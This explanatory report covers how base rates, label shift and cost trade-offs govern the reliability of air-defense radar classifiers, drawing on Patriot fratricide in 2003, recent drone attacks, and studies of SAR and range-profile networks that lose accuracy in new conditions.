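A public count of friendly flights exists for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but not for the Red Sea. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The ratio is about 4,600 friendly flights per missile, which the Board rounded to 4,000. It also estimated that some 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

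When threats are very rare among friendly traffic, a classifier can label 99 percent of tracks correctly and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

### From error rates to the value of an alarm

Testers usually describe a classifier by its detection rate, the share of real threats that it labels as threats, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless objects that it labels as threats. An operator looking at a missile symbol needs the positive predictive value, the share of threat labels that are correct. It depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are threats.

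Bayes' rule connects them. Call the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b. Out of N tracks, N × b are threats, and the classifier labels a share d of those. The other N × (1 − b) tracks are harmless, and it labels a share f of those as well. N cancels out, which leaves:

positive predictive value = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If each sortie in 2003 counts as one track, a classifier that catches 99 percent of missiles would detect 8.9 of the nine on average. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would also label 410 of the 41,000 friendly flights as missiles. Only 8.9 of its 419 alarms, or about 2 percent, would be real.

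| False-positive rate | False alarms in 30 days | Positive predictive value | Error-free friendly tracks needed to demonstrate the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 410, or 14 a day | 2% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 41, or one every 18 hours | 18% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4, or one a week | 68% | 30,000 |
| 0.00022% | 0.09, or one in 11 such wars | 99% | 1.4 million |

To keep false alarms to one in every hundred alarms, the classifier could mislabel only about two friendly flights in a million. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 percent increases the positive predictive value only from 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

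The same calculation is easier with odds. A classifier with 99 percent detection and 1 percent false positives is 99 times as likely to raise an alarm for a missile as for an aircraft. But there were about 4,556 aircraft for every missile, so the odds that an alarm was real were 99 to 4,556, or about 1 to 46. A second, equally accurate check multiplies the odds by another 99, which raises the probability that a double alarm is real to about 68 percent. This holds only if the two checks make independent errors. A transponder query often doesn't meet this condition, because the classifier has already used the missing reply as evidence.

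### One track per sortie is a simplification

A false-positive rate needs a unit, such as per check or per flight. Patriot's computer updates its labels every few seconds. If a battery follows a jet for ten minutes and reclassifies it every five seconds, it classifies the jet 120 times. A false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per check would become 1.2 percent per flight if the checks were independent, and the invasion would have produced about 490 false alarms instead of four. In practice the checks are correlated, because a failed transponder stays failed and a jet on a steady descent keeps giving similar readings. The real rate per flight would therefore be somewhere between 0.01 and 1.2 percent.

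Each extra battery that sees a jet also adds a chance of error, although if one battery misclassifies a jet, a neighbor running the same software probably will too. Sixty batteries and 41,000 sorties make about 2.5 million battery-sortie pairs, or 2.2 million using the 54 batteries counted in the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. These are upper limits, because most jets never came within range of most batteries.

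### Two engagements in eleven

Hawley gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate as 18 percent, or two of 11 engagements. The other nine destroyed ballistic missiles. The general who commanded the Army's air-defense center found the rate unacceptable and asked for the study Hawley's team carried out.

The engagements had a positive predictive value of 82 percent. The other 18 percent were two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, which over 41,000 sorties gives a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000. The 18 percent is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust Patriot's next launch, and the one in 20,000 is relevant to a pilot judging the risk of a flight.

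Both figures measure the classifier together with the crew or automatic mode that acts on its labels. Nobody has published how many false missile labels crews ignored, but Alpha battery's officers overruled at least one on the night the F/A-18 was lost. So probably fewer than 82 percent of Patriot's missile labels were correct, perhaps far fewer. Because there were only 11 engagements, the long-run error rate could also be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

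The figure also mixes two kinds of label. Ten of the engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those ten was wrong. The eleventh was against the Tornado, which had been labeled an anti-radiation missile. No Patriot engagement in Hawley's count destroyed a real anti-radiation missile. If Iraq never fired one at a battery, the base rate for that label was zero, and every track that got it was mislabeled, however good the criteria were. Commanders could not have known that in advance. The combined odds are already bad, but including the nine real ballistic missiles makes them look better than they were for the rule that led to the Tornado crew's deaths.

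### The tests that would be needed

The last column of the table uses the 3/n limit for a classifier that makes no mistakes in n independent cases. Showing that a classifier mislabels no more than 2.2 friendly flights in a million takes about 1.4 million independent friendly tracks with no errors, which is 33 times the number of flights the coalition flew over Iraq. American aircraft flew more than 250 sorties a day in the 2026 war with Iran, according to News' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026). At 250 sorties a day, collecting 1.4 million tracks would take about 15 years.

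A good classifier could easily fail such a test. If its true error rate were half the target, or 1.1 in a million, it would make 1.5 errors on average over 1.4 million tracks and have only about a 22 percent chance of making none. After one error, the testers would need about 2.2 million tracks in all to support the same claim.

Detection is also hard to demonstrate because there are so few real missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent. Testers would need about 300 missile tracks without a miss to support the 99 percent rate assumed above.

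Simulators can easily produce millions of tracks, but the limit then applies to simulated traffic. The simulator's programmers may have left out whatever causes the next error, as apparently happened with IFF in Patriot's simulator.

A short written rule avoids part of this burden because an engineer can break its failure into steps and measure each one, which nobody can do for a large network just by reading it. The toy rule labels a friendly jet a missile only if its transponder is silent and its flight path enters the missile region. If maintenance records showed silent transponders on one flight in 100, flight plans showed such approaches on one in 1,000, and the two were independent, the rule would mislabel one flight in 100,000, or 0.4 aircraft over the whole invasion. Testers can estimate the two separate rates from thousands of flights instead of millions. The estimate would be wrong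 if silent transponders and dangerous approaches tended to occur together, for example because battle damage causes both. It also covers only errors that start with a real aircraft, so it excludes false tracks like the one Hawley describes over Karbala.

### Correcting a network's scores for the real mix

A network trained on the 2003 mix could label every track an aircraft and be right 99.98 percent of the time. To prevent this, engineers often train on equal numbers of each class. Real traffic then has a different class mix from the training data, a mismatch called label shift, so the network's scores need correcting.

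Call the network's score s, the share of threats in its training data t, and the share of threats in the real traffic b. The corrected probability that the track is a threat is:

p = s × (b / t) / [ s × (b / t) + (1 − s) × (1 − b) / (1 − t) ]

If the training data has equal classes, t is 0.5. At the 2003 odds, b is 0.00022, and only about 2 percent of tracks that score 0.99 would be missiles, even if the network's scores were perfectly calibrated on its training mix. A track would need a score of 0.9998 to have a 50 percent chance of being a missile.

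If the toy learned function was fitted to equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, the same correction means subtracting 8.4, the natural logarithm of 4,556, from the score z. The returning jet with the dead transponder had z = 0.2 and p = 0.55, and its corrected probability is about 0.03 percent. The missile at 600 m/s had z = 10.6, and its corrected probability is about 90 percent. The correction separates these two tracks well without retraining. But a slow missile at 280 m/s, descending at 60 m/s straight toward the radar, has z = 2.6, and its probability drops from 93 percent to 0.3 percent, so the battery would ignore it.

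A learned classifier has an advantage over a rule-based one if someone can supply b, because its score can then be corrected. A rule-based classifier has no score to correct, so its programmers can only move the thresholds, which changes the detection and false-positive rates together.

The base rate b is unknown before a war. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft assigns a track a 0.999 probability of being a missile. If the enemy fires nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, the actual probability is 18 percent. With 90 missiles it is 69 percent, and with one missile it is about 2 percent. Planners in early 2003 would have had to guess how many missiles Iraq had, how many it would fire, and how many of those would come toward a battery.

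Counting alarms during the war doesn't settle the question either. A classifier with 99 percent detection and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would have raised about 50 alarms over the invasion, nine of them real. If its false-positive rate in Iraq had been 0.12 percent, it would have raised 49 alarms with no missiles present. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to know the false-positive rate under local conditions very precisely, or identify the aircraft or missile behind each alarm.

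The base rate also changes from hour to hour. Coalition aircraft flew about 57 sorties an hour in 2003. In an hour when three missiles were also in the air, the classifier with a 1 percent false-positive rate would have had a positive predictive value of about 84 percent, compared with 2 percent over the whole war. In the many hours without missiles, the value was zero. A launch report from another radar or a satellite can therefore help a crew judge whether a missile symbol is correct more than a better classifier would. It can also mislead them, because friendly jets may be returning during a barrage.

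### Weighing a shot at a friend against a missed threat

The probability alone doesn't tell a crew whether to fire, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let F be the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft, M the cost of letting a threat through, and p the corrected probability that the track is a threat. If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If the crew holds fire, it is p × M. Firing is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which works out to:

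p > F / (F + M)

If a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew and a missed missile would kill two soldiers, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent probability that the track is a missile. If the missile would kill 20 soldiers, the threshold is 2/22, or about 9 percent. These thresholds apply only if the interceptor always works. If it stops only half the threats, firing at a missile saves ten lives on average instead of 20, and the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

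For a network trained on balanced classes, the cost ratio and the base rate combine into a single test on the raw score s, which is to fire when s / (1 − s) > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b. With two aircrew weighed against 20 soldiers at the 2003 odds, the right-hand side is about 456, so the score would have to exceed about 0.998. A tenfold error in the base rate shifts this threshold about as much as a tenfold error in the cost ratio. Armies debate the costs of mistakes in their rules of engagement but tend to leave the base rate as an unstated assumption.

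Different responses also need different thresholds. Sending people to a shelter does far less harm than firing a missile, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of a threat. If a missed warning is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.1 percent. Nearly every alarm from the air defenses around Washington is false. Birds can trigger false alerts several times a month in season, according to The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense*. These false alerts are tolerable as long as they lead to a closer look and not to a launch.

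On 28 January 2024, an attack drone that the defenders had missed hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, and killed three soldiers. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two unnamed officials who thought the defenders might have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time. About a week later, The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported an early military assessment that the drone had flown too low to be detected.

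The Army's final investigation contradicts both accounts. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act, with more than half of it withheld. At about 5:31 a.m. the radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed, and nobody assessed the unknown object, which exploded four minutes later. On this account, the returning drone drew the crew's attention, but nobody mistook the attacker for it. The crew, however, told investigators that they had seen two objects and judged them to be birds or too far away to worry about. If the attacker was one of those objects, the crew did classify it, but incorrectly.

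The base had no weapon that could shoot down drones, only electronic systems for disabling or diverting them, so the useful decision was whether to order about 350 people to take cover. Four minutes was enough time for many of them to do so. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a report that local militias were discussing an attack, which made an unknown track heading for the base much more likely to be hostile than on an ordinary morning. The crew should have sounded the alarm under almost any weighing of a false alarm against a missed attack. The radars didn't classify objects as drones. Such a label might have helped, and so might an officer on the night shift, because the investigators found that the crew, under an enlisted leader, didn't feel empowered to make important decisions.

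After a similar loss, Israel's air force chose to accept more false alarms. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone hit a training base and killed four soldiers after air controllers wrongly concluded that it had crashed into the sea. According to Ynetnews' *This is how the Hezbollah UAV evaded detection, with fatal results*, radar had picked it up again for a minute and a half, but it was one of hundreds of low-flying objects, many of them birds, and nobody classified it as a drone. The air force's commander ordered wider margins for alerts to towns and bases, and the military warned that more false alerts might follow. His order lowered the alarm threshold without changing the classifier. The formula gives a lower threshold when M is larger, or threats are more common, than planners had assumed.

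### The mix in Ukraine and the Gulf

Recent wars involve far more threats. By March 2026, Russia was routinely launching as many as 700 missiles and drones a day at Ukraine, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That is almost 80 times as many in a day as Patriot engaged in the whole invasion of Iraq. Calculating the base rate would also require a count of Ukraine's own aircraft and drones in the air at the time.

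Rough counts of both friendly flights and threats exist for the war with Iran. American aircraft flew about 10,000 sorties in 38 days. Newsmax's *Gen. Caine* (2026) quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that American and Gulf forces had intercepted 1,700 ballistic missiles and drones. Jalal's *DATA* (2026), one analyst's apparently unverified tally, counts more than 7,911 Iranian and Iran-linked projectiles, including those fired at Israel. In this war, the poor classifier from the top row of the table, with its 1 percent false-positive rate, would have a positive predictive value of about 94 percent with the lower threat count and 99 percent with the higher one, compared with 2 percent in 2003. Israeli, Gulf and civilian flights would add harmless tracks. Ten times as many harmless tracks would reduce the 94 percent to 63 percent, still far above the 2003 value.

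The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation made sense for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The software may therefore work better where threats make up a larger share of the traffic than they did in Iraq.

A high positive predictive value does not make friendly pilots any safer. The expected number of friendly flights mislabeled as threats is the false-positive rate times the number of friendly flights, regardless of how many enemy missiles there are. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier whose alarms are right 94 percent of the time would still label 100 of the 10,000 American sorties as threats. Crews who learn from experience that the alarms are nearly always right may also check them less carefully.

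Three F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on the third day of the war, when Iran was launching most heavily. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* links the losses to the difficulty of keeping track of aircraft in a sky saturated with drones. That is plausible, but it is the analysts' inference, not an investigation's finding, and press reports attribute the shots to a fighter pilot rather than a ground battery.

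The mix also changed during the war and differed between countries. CSIS reports that Iran's launches dropped quickly after the first four days, while attacks on Saudi Arabia rose after the first week and attacks on Kuwait picked up again on day 15. In Jalal's tally, the United Arab Emirates faced almost nine times as many projectiles as Qatar. A network corrected for the mix in the Emirates in the first week would have been badly miscalibrated for Qatar in the fourth.

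The mix of traffic also differed between radars. CSIS says that American and Gulf forces generally did not use Patriot against drones, leaving those to helicopters, aircraft and short-range defenses. The Gamekeeper counts give an idea of the harmless traffic that drone-hunting radars see. The radar at the quietest site followed about 6,500 tracks an hour, or 156,000 a day. The Emirates detected 812 drones in roughly the first four days of the war, according to Reuters (2026), or about 200 a day. If one such radar had seen all of them among that much harmless traffic, a classifier with 99 percent detection and a 1 percent false-positive rate would have been right in only about 11 percent of its alarms. This is only an illustration, since the Gulf may have fewer birds than Britain or France, but a country under one of the heaviest drone attacks on record could still have a low base rate at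 the radar that has to find the drones.

All of these calculations cover only objects that the radar has already turned into tracks. On 1 March, a drone struck Port Shuaiba in Kuwait as troops were leaving their bunkers after an all clear, killing six American soldiers. According to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, neither radar nor any other defense had detected it, and no alarm sounded. Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* identifies it as a jet-powered version of the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone. If the radar never sees one drone in ten, a classifier that catches 99 percent of tracked drones catches only 89 percent of all drones. The Emirati figure of 755 drones intercepted out of 812 detected doesn't account for such a gap, because it excludes drones that nobody detected.

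## How much learned radar classifiers lose in new conditions

The estimates for Iraq and the Gulf assume that a classifier's detection and false-positive rates stay the same wherever it is used. Engineers check this by training a network on data from one set of conditions and testing it on data from another. Most public radar tests of this kind use synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of parked vehicles, taken from an aircraft or drone.

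The percentages for parked vehicles probably overstate how often an air-defense classifier would be wrong, because telling 40 kinds of car and truck apart is harder than telling a jet from a missile. They are more useful for finding out which changes in conditions reduce accuracy, and why.

### Two sets of parked vehicles

The older test set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, released in the 1990s. It contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle, mostly on the same grassland, with the vehicle in the center of each image. In the usual test, researchers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks classify about 99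 percent of the test images correctly.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of target recognition in SAR images still rely on the MSTAR dataset. They spent nearly two years at China's National University of Defense Technology building a harder dataset, also named ATRNet-STAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five places (a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil), at four depression angles and in two radar frequency bands. Its 194,324 images include each picture in two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 different pictures.

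Researchers test classifiers under standard operating conditions, where the training and test pictures come from similar circumstances, and extended operating conditions, where one circumstance changes between them, such as the scenery or the viewing angle. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks under both. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt, an early-2020s network design pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the best accuracy of any of the ten. Guessing would score 2.5 percent.

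| What changed between training and test | ConvNeXt | Best of ten networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Direction of view, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 21.1% | 29.0% |
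| Scenery, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 33.6% |

ConvNeXt lost 8 to 13 points when the frequency band or polarization changed, and more than 50 when the angle or scenery changed. The networks had fewer training images in the extended tests (about 19,600 for the scenery test, compared with 68,000 for the random split), so the changed conditions don't account for all of the loss.

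### Recognizing the ground instead of the vehicle

A network can get a high score without using the vehicle if something else in the image correlates with the right answer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested for this on both sets. It is a single-author preprint, and Shaya used Claude, an AI model, to help write the code and the text. The code is public.

Shaya trained ConvNeXt on three versions of the pictures, each 128 pixels square. The first was the full picture, the second had a square over the vehicle blanked out, and the third had everything outside that square blanked out. The square was the same size in every picture of a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Each figure below is the average of three training runs from different random starting points.

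| Test | Full picture | Vehicle blanked out | Only the vehicle shown | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, standard conditions | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard conditions | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out pictures from the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network identified the correct vehicle 73.3 percent of the time when shown only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network can learn to use anything that separates the classes, so if each vehicle was imaged on its own patch of ground, the network can identify the vehicle from the ground. A random split of the ATRNet-STAR images makes this easy, because images of the same vehicle in the same spot end up in both the training and test data. The details of the MSTAR collection that might explain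 the result there are not public.

An invented example shows how the same habit causes errors in a new place. Suppose the vehicle's shape adds 2 to the correct class's score and the familiar ground around it adds 3. In a new scene, the ground looks more like the ground around a different vehicle in training, so it adds 3 to that vehicle's score instead. The wrong class now wins by 3 to 2, although the evidence from the shape hasn't changed. With the ground hidden, the correct class would win by 2 to 0.

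This fits Shaya's last row, where hiding the background raised accuracy by eight points, but it explains only a small part of the loss. Even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7 percent to 30.8 percent in the new scenes. One reason is that the square Shaya left visible was 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle measured about 45 by 45 pixels, so around two thirds of the square was still ground. Another is that new surroundings change the vehicle's own echo, which cropping cannot undo. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings can put a vehicle in radar shadow and that echoes from nearby trees can land on top of it.

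The blanked-out pictures may also have kept some trace of the vehicle. A vehicle 2 meters high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 meters long at a 15-degree depression angle, which probably reached past the edge of Shaya's square. A shadow should also have helped in the new scenes, at least where clutter didn't hide it, but accuracy there was only 6.9 percent. A network given only the position of the blank square scored 5.2 percent.

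Shaya's figures roughly agree with Liu and colleagues' published baselines. Liu's ConvNeXt scored 16.5 percent on the new scenes against Shaya's 22.8 percent, and the gap was much wider in woodland, at 4.2 against 20.0 percent. The training recipes differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain by several points, but both versions classified fewer than a quarter of the images correctly. Liu's best network on this test, which was also trained to outline the vehicle, scored 33.6 percent, about the same as Shaya's network when given only the vehicle.

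Researchers had hoped that pretraining networks on large collections of radar images would make them pay more attention to the vehicle. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. On full images it matched ConvNeXt or beat it by half a point, but with the vehicle blanked out it beat ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 on ATRNet-STAR. SARATR-X had therefore learned more from the ground than ConvNeXt had, which the usual test score did not reveal. On new scenes it got 16.8 percent right. Shaya guesses that SARATR-X learned the texture of terrain by filling in hidden parts of images during pretraining, but nobody has tested this.

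Shaya credits two papers by Schumacher and coauthors, from 2004 and 2005, with showing that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR because its training and test images shared the same ground. A 2020 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, still listed this as a major deficiency of the dataset.

### Viewing angle

An air-defense radar can't choose the angle from which it sees a target. Shaya measured how much accuracy falls at unfamiliar angles by training networks on some of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR and testing them on the others. Every network trained on 230 pictures of each vehicle type, so adding angles didn't add data. On average, accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89 percent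 of the time on new pictures from that angle.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | |

Accuracy varied considerably around the averages. It stayed above 70 percent across the 15-degree gap between 30 and 45 degrees, but across the equal gap between 45 and 60 degrees it was 41.6 percent in one direction and 49.8 percent in the other.

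Geometry explains part of the loss. The 2-meter vehicle's shadow shrinks from 7.5 meters at 15 degrees to 3.5 at 30, 2.0 at 45 and 1.2 at 60. Its roof also appears too close to the radar, by about half a meter at 15 degrees and 3.5 meters at 60, because the echo from the roof returns sooner than the echo from the ground under it. The vehicle's outline at one angle therefore differs from the outline a network learned at another. Shaya suggests that these effects change fastest at steep angles, which would explain why 60 degrees was the hardest. The roof's shift does, but the shadow changes fastest at shallow angles, so geometry of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

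Training on more angles did not help when the amount of data stayed fixed. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees. Replacing half of its training images with images from 15 degrees lowered the score to 63.9 percent, because fewer examples came from the angle nearest the test. The result might be different with more data at every angle.

Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15 degrees on about 24,400 images, roughly three times as many as Shaya used. It scored 63.2 percent at 30 degrees (against Shaya's 54.6), 45.1 at 45 degrees (against 41.0) and 21.3 at 60 degrees (against 22.4). The extra data seem to have helped when the change in angle was small but not when it was large.

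They also trained on pictures from only one 60-degree sector around the vehicle. ConvNeXt's accuracy was 36.6 and 26.2 percent in the two neighboring sectors and 13.5 and 10.6 percent in the next two. It rose to 19.9 percent in the sector opposite the training views, probably because a vehicle's outline is similar from the front and from behind. This matters for aircraft because a battery that collects its examples as friendly jets fly out will see them from behind, but has to recognize them from the front when they return.

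### When only some types are missing

A military library of radar signatures is never equally complete for every target. Shaya imitated this by training on 30 vehicle types with images at two depression angles and ten with images at only one, then testing at the angle the ten lacked. Shaya rotated the groups so that each of the 40 types lacked training images at the test angle once, and kept the number of images per type constant.

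With training at 15 degrees and testing at 60, adding 60-degree pictures of 30 types to the library lowered the network's accuracy on the ten types that still had none from 22.4 to 9.0 percent. With a 30-degree gap between training and testing, accuracy on those ten fell from 41.0 to 28.7 percent, and with a 15-degree gap it fell only from 71.0 to 68.6 percent.

The mechanism is probably similar to the one for background. Every training picture from 60 degrees showed one of the 30 complete types, so the network probably learned to treat signs of a steep angle, such as a short shadow, as evidence for those types and against the other ten. At the largest gap, it misclassified 89.5 percent of the pictures of the missing types as one of the 30.

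Shaya calls these identifications "confident", but the study counted labels and did not report the network's confidence scores, so its evidence does not support that word. The errors would still be hard to notice in ordinary testing. The complete types scored 69 to 86 percent at the same angle, so a tester with pictures of only those types would conclude that the network worked there.

Suppose an air-defense network was trained on friendly jets seen from every direction but on an enemy missile seen only from the side, because the only recordings of the missile came from a test launch that crossed in front of the radar. A missile flying at the battery is seen nose-on, and every nose-on example in the training data was a friendly jet. If Shaya's result carries over, the network would tend to call the missile a jet. If it had instead been trained on simulated missiles from every angle and friendly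 jets only from the side, it would tend to call a returning jet a missile.

Shaya proposes a precaution that doesn't require a better network. When the angle of view is known, a program can compute how far it is from the nearest training example of each candidate type and pass the case to a person if the gap is large. An air-defense battery would have to estimate the angle from the track. For ships, *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* found that a simple filter could estimate the angle from position reports with a typical error below 3 degrees, though it was off by 11 to 12 degrees in the worst tenth of cases.

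### Training on simulated echoes

Radar images of vehicles provide the best public evidence of how well simulated training data can replace missing recordings, because the MSTAR dataset contains real measurements to test against.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of one network on simulated radar images of ten vehicles, varying only the random starting weights. Without added noise, copies trained this way correctly classified between 11 and 26 percent of measured images, where guessing would get 10 percent. Adding heavy random noise to the training images, so that the networks could not rely on fine detail, raised the range to between 73 and 92 percent. The team chose the noise level by testing on the same measured images, which makes the higher figures slightly optimistic.

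The 50 copies differed much more in accuracy when the angle changed. On 1,345 measured pictures from angles like the training ones, their accuracy ranged from 70 to 87 percent. On 114 measured pictures of two of the vehicles from a steeper angle of about 30 degrees, it ranged from 11 to 96 percent and averaged 54. Two copies that scored 79.9 and 81.1 percent at the familiar angles scored 67.5 and 44.7 percent at the steeper one. This spread is too wide to be explained by the small number of steep pictures. Testing one network therefore reveals little about how another will behave in new conditions, even if engineers trained both in exactly the same way. The same applies to a network retrained after an update.

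Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, report better results from a method designed for the purpose. They downloaded one ordinary 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle, simulated 21,600 pictures, and randomly varied the resolution, noise and background during training. Their networks classified about 86 percent of the measured MSTAR pictures correctly, compared with 99 percent for networks trained on real MSTAR pictures. Some of that advantage may come from having seen similar ground in training, but Shaya's network reached 98.5 percent with most of the ground hidden, so flaws in the simulation probably account for most of the difference.

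Camus and colleagues also showed that scores depend on how the simulation models the ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beside it, and rougher ground scatters these extra echoes more. Networks trained without the echoes scored 77.9 percent. Those trained with perfectly flat ground scored 79.4 percent, and those with various kinds of rough ground scored between 82.3 and 86.4 percent. Training on nine kinds of ground at once and averaging five networks gave 87 percent, with no need to guess the right kind.

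Simulation can look better than this on an easier test. Rainey and colleagues trained their networks on SAMPLE, a set of matched simulated and measured pictures on which other researchers had reached almost 95 percent. Camus and colleagues write that the same methods dropped to 66 percent in a slightly less favorable setting. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), SAMPLE is favorable because its pictures cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, and its makers used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to build the simulated ones. They also shifted each measured picture to line up with its simulated twin, which nobody can do for a target they have never measured. Even so, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), SAMPLE's simulated ground is one uniform rough surface, and its grain and brightness differ noticeably from those of real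 ground.

### Aircraft, drones and birds

The closest equivalent for aircraft is a test of jamming. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* trained networks to recognize aircraft from jammed range profiles, which list echo strengths along the line of sight, and then tested them on six jammer settings that were not in the training data. On simulated profiles of six aircraft types, including the F-16 and the B-2, an existing network's accuracy fell from 93.4 to 70.5 percent. The accuracy of the paper's new network fell from 97.2 to 84.3 percent on the same profiles, and from 97.3 to 89.0 percent on measured profiles of five airliner types. These losses are much smaller than those for new scenery on the ground. Still, the error rate on the measured airliners rose about fourfold, and an enemy can choose jammer settings that are missing from the training data.

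Tests on real aircraft at unfamiliar viewing angles are harder to find, because researchers usually choose data that avoid such angles. *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition* (2020) uses measured profiles of a Yak-42, an An-26 and a Cessna Citation. Like earlier studies, it uses training data that cover almost every viewing direction in the test data, so only the elevation differs. The ten airliner types in *Physics-Guided Dual-Branch Fusion Model for High-Resolution Range Profile Target Recognition* all flew the same fixed route, so the training and test sets have nearly identical viewing angles.

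Simulation gives researchers more freedom to choose fighter types and viewing angles. *HRRPGraphNet* (2024) trains on three fighter types at one vertical angle and tests at another 12 degrees away. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) uses twelve simulated aircraft types, but views them from only 60 degrees of the circle. Because both the aircraft and the radar are simulated, these tests also don't measure the loss from moving to real radar data, which was large for the vehicle classifiers.

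Classifiers can learn shortcuts even when the radar data shows no ground. In the ship study that estimated viewing angles, one data set held 100 ships with only 24 different lengths. A network that read sequences of profiles identified 65 percent correctly, and 96 percent once it also received the viewing angle. The researchers suspect that the angle partly revealed each ship's identity, because each ship had its own pattern of angles in the data. On their other data set, which covered the angles more evenly, adding the angle improved the same network by only about 11 points. A classifier trained on airliners or fighters that each keep to their own routes could learn the routes in the same way, and it would then fail when an air planner changed them.

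Drone classifiers can be expected to lose accuracy in new conditions because a drone's rotor signature depends on how and where it flies. *μDopplerTag* (2026) compares the signature of a drone hovering in a test chamber with those of drones flying outdoors. In the chamber, the rotors produce thin, steady lines. Outdoors, the drone's own movement shifts the lines, the front and rear rotors can turn at different speeds, and the signature weakens as the drone moves away from the radar. A network trained on the chamber recordings would therefore learn from lines that are rarely as clean in the field. The number of drones it would miss, or birds it would classify as drones, would have to be measured separately, and no public study seems to have trained a drone-and-bird classifier at one radar site and reported its accuracy at another.

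No public dataset for telling aircraft from missiles appears to include measured radar tracks or profiles of anti-radiation missiles in flight, or of combat aircraft returning damaged, with silent transponders or with unusual loads under the wings. None appears to cover the same aircraft types observed by the same model of radar in two regions, which an army would need to estimate how much a classifier's performance drops when a battery moves. Armed forces may hold recordings like these.

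### The same changes applied to a written rule

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares a written rule with a neural network under the same change of conditions. All ten classifiers in the ATRNet-STAR comparison are neural networks, though one of them, LDSF, includes an explicit model of the points on a vehicle that reflect most strongly. LDSF did better than ConvNeXt in new scenes (29.7 against 16.5 percent) but much worse on a new frequency band (60.9 against 88.4 percent). Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on the new band to the phase of the radar signal, which LDSF uses and ConvNeXt does not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explicit knowledge.

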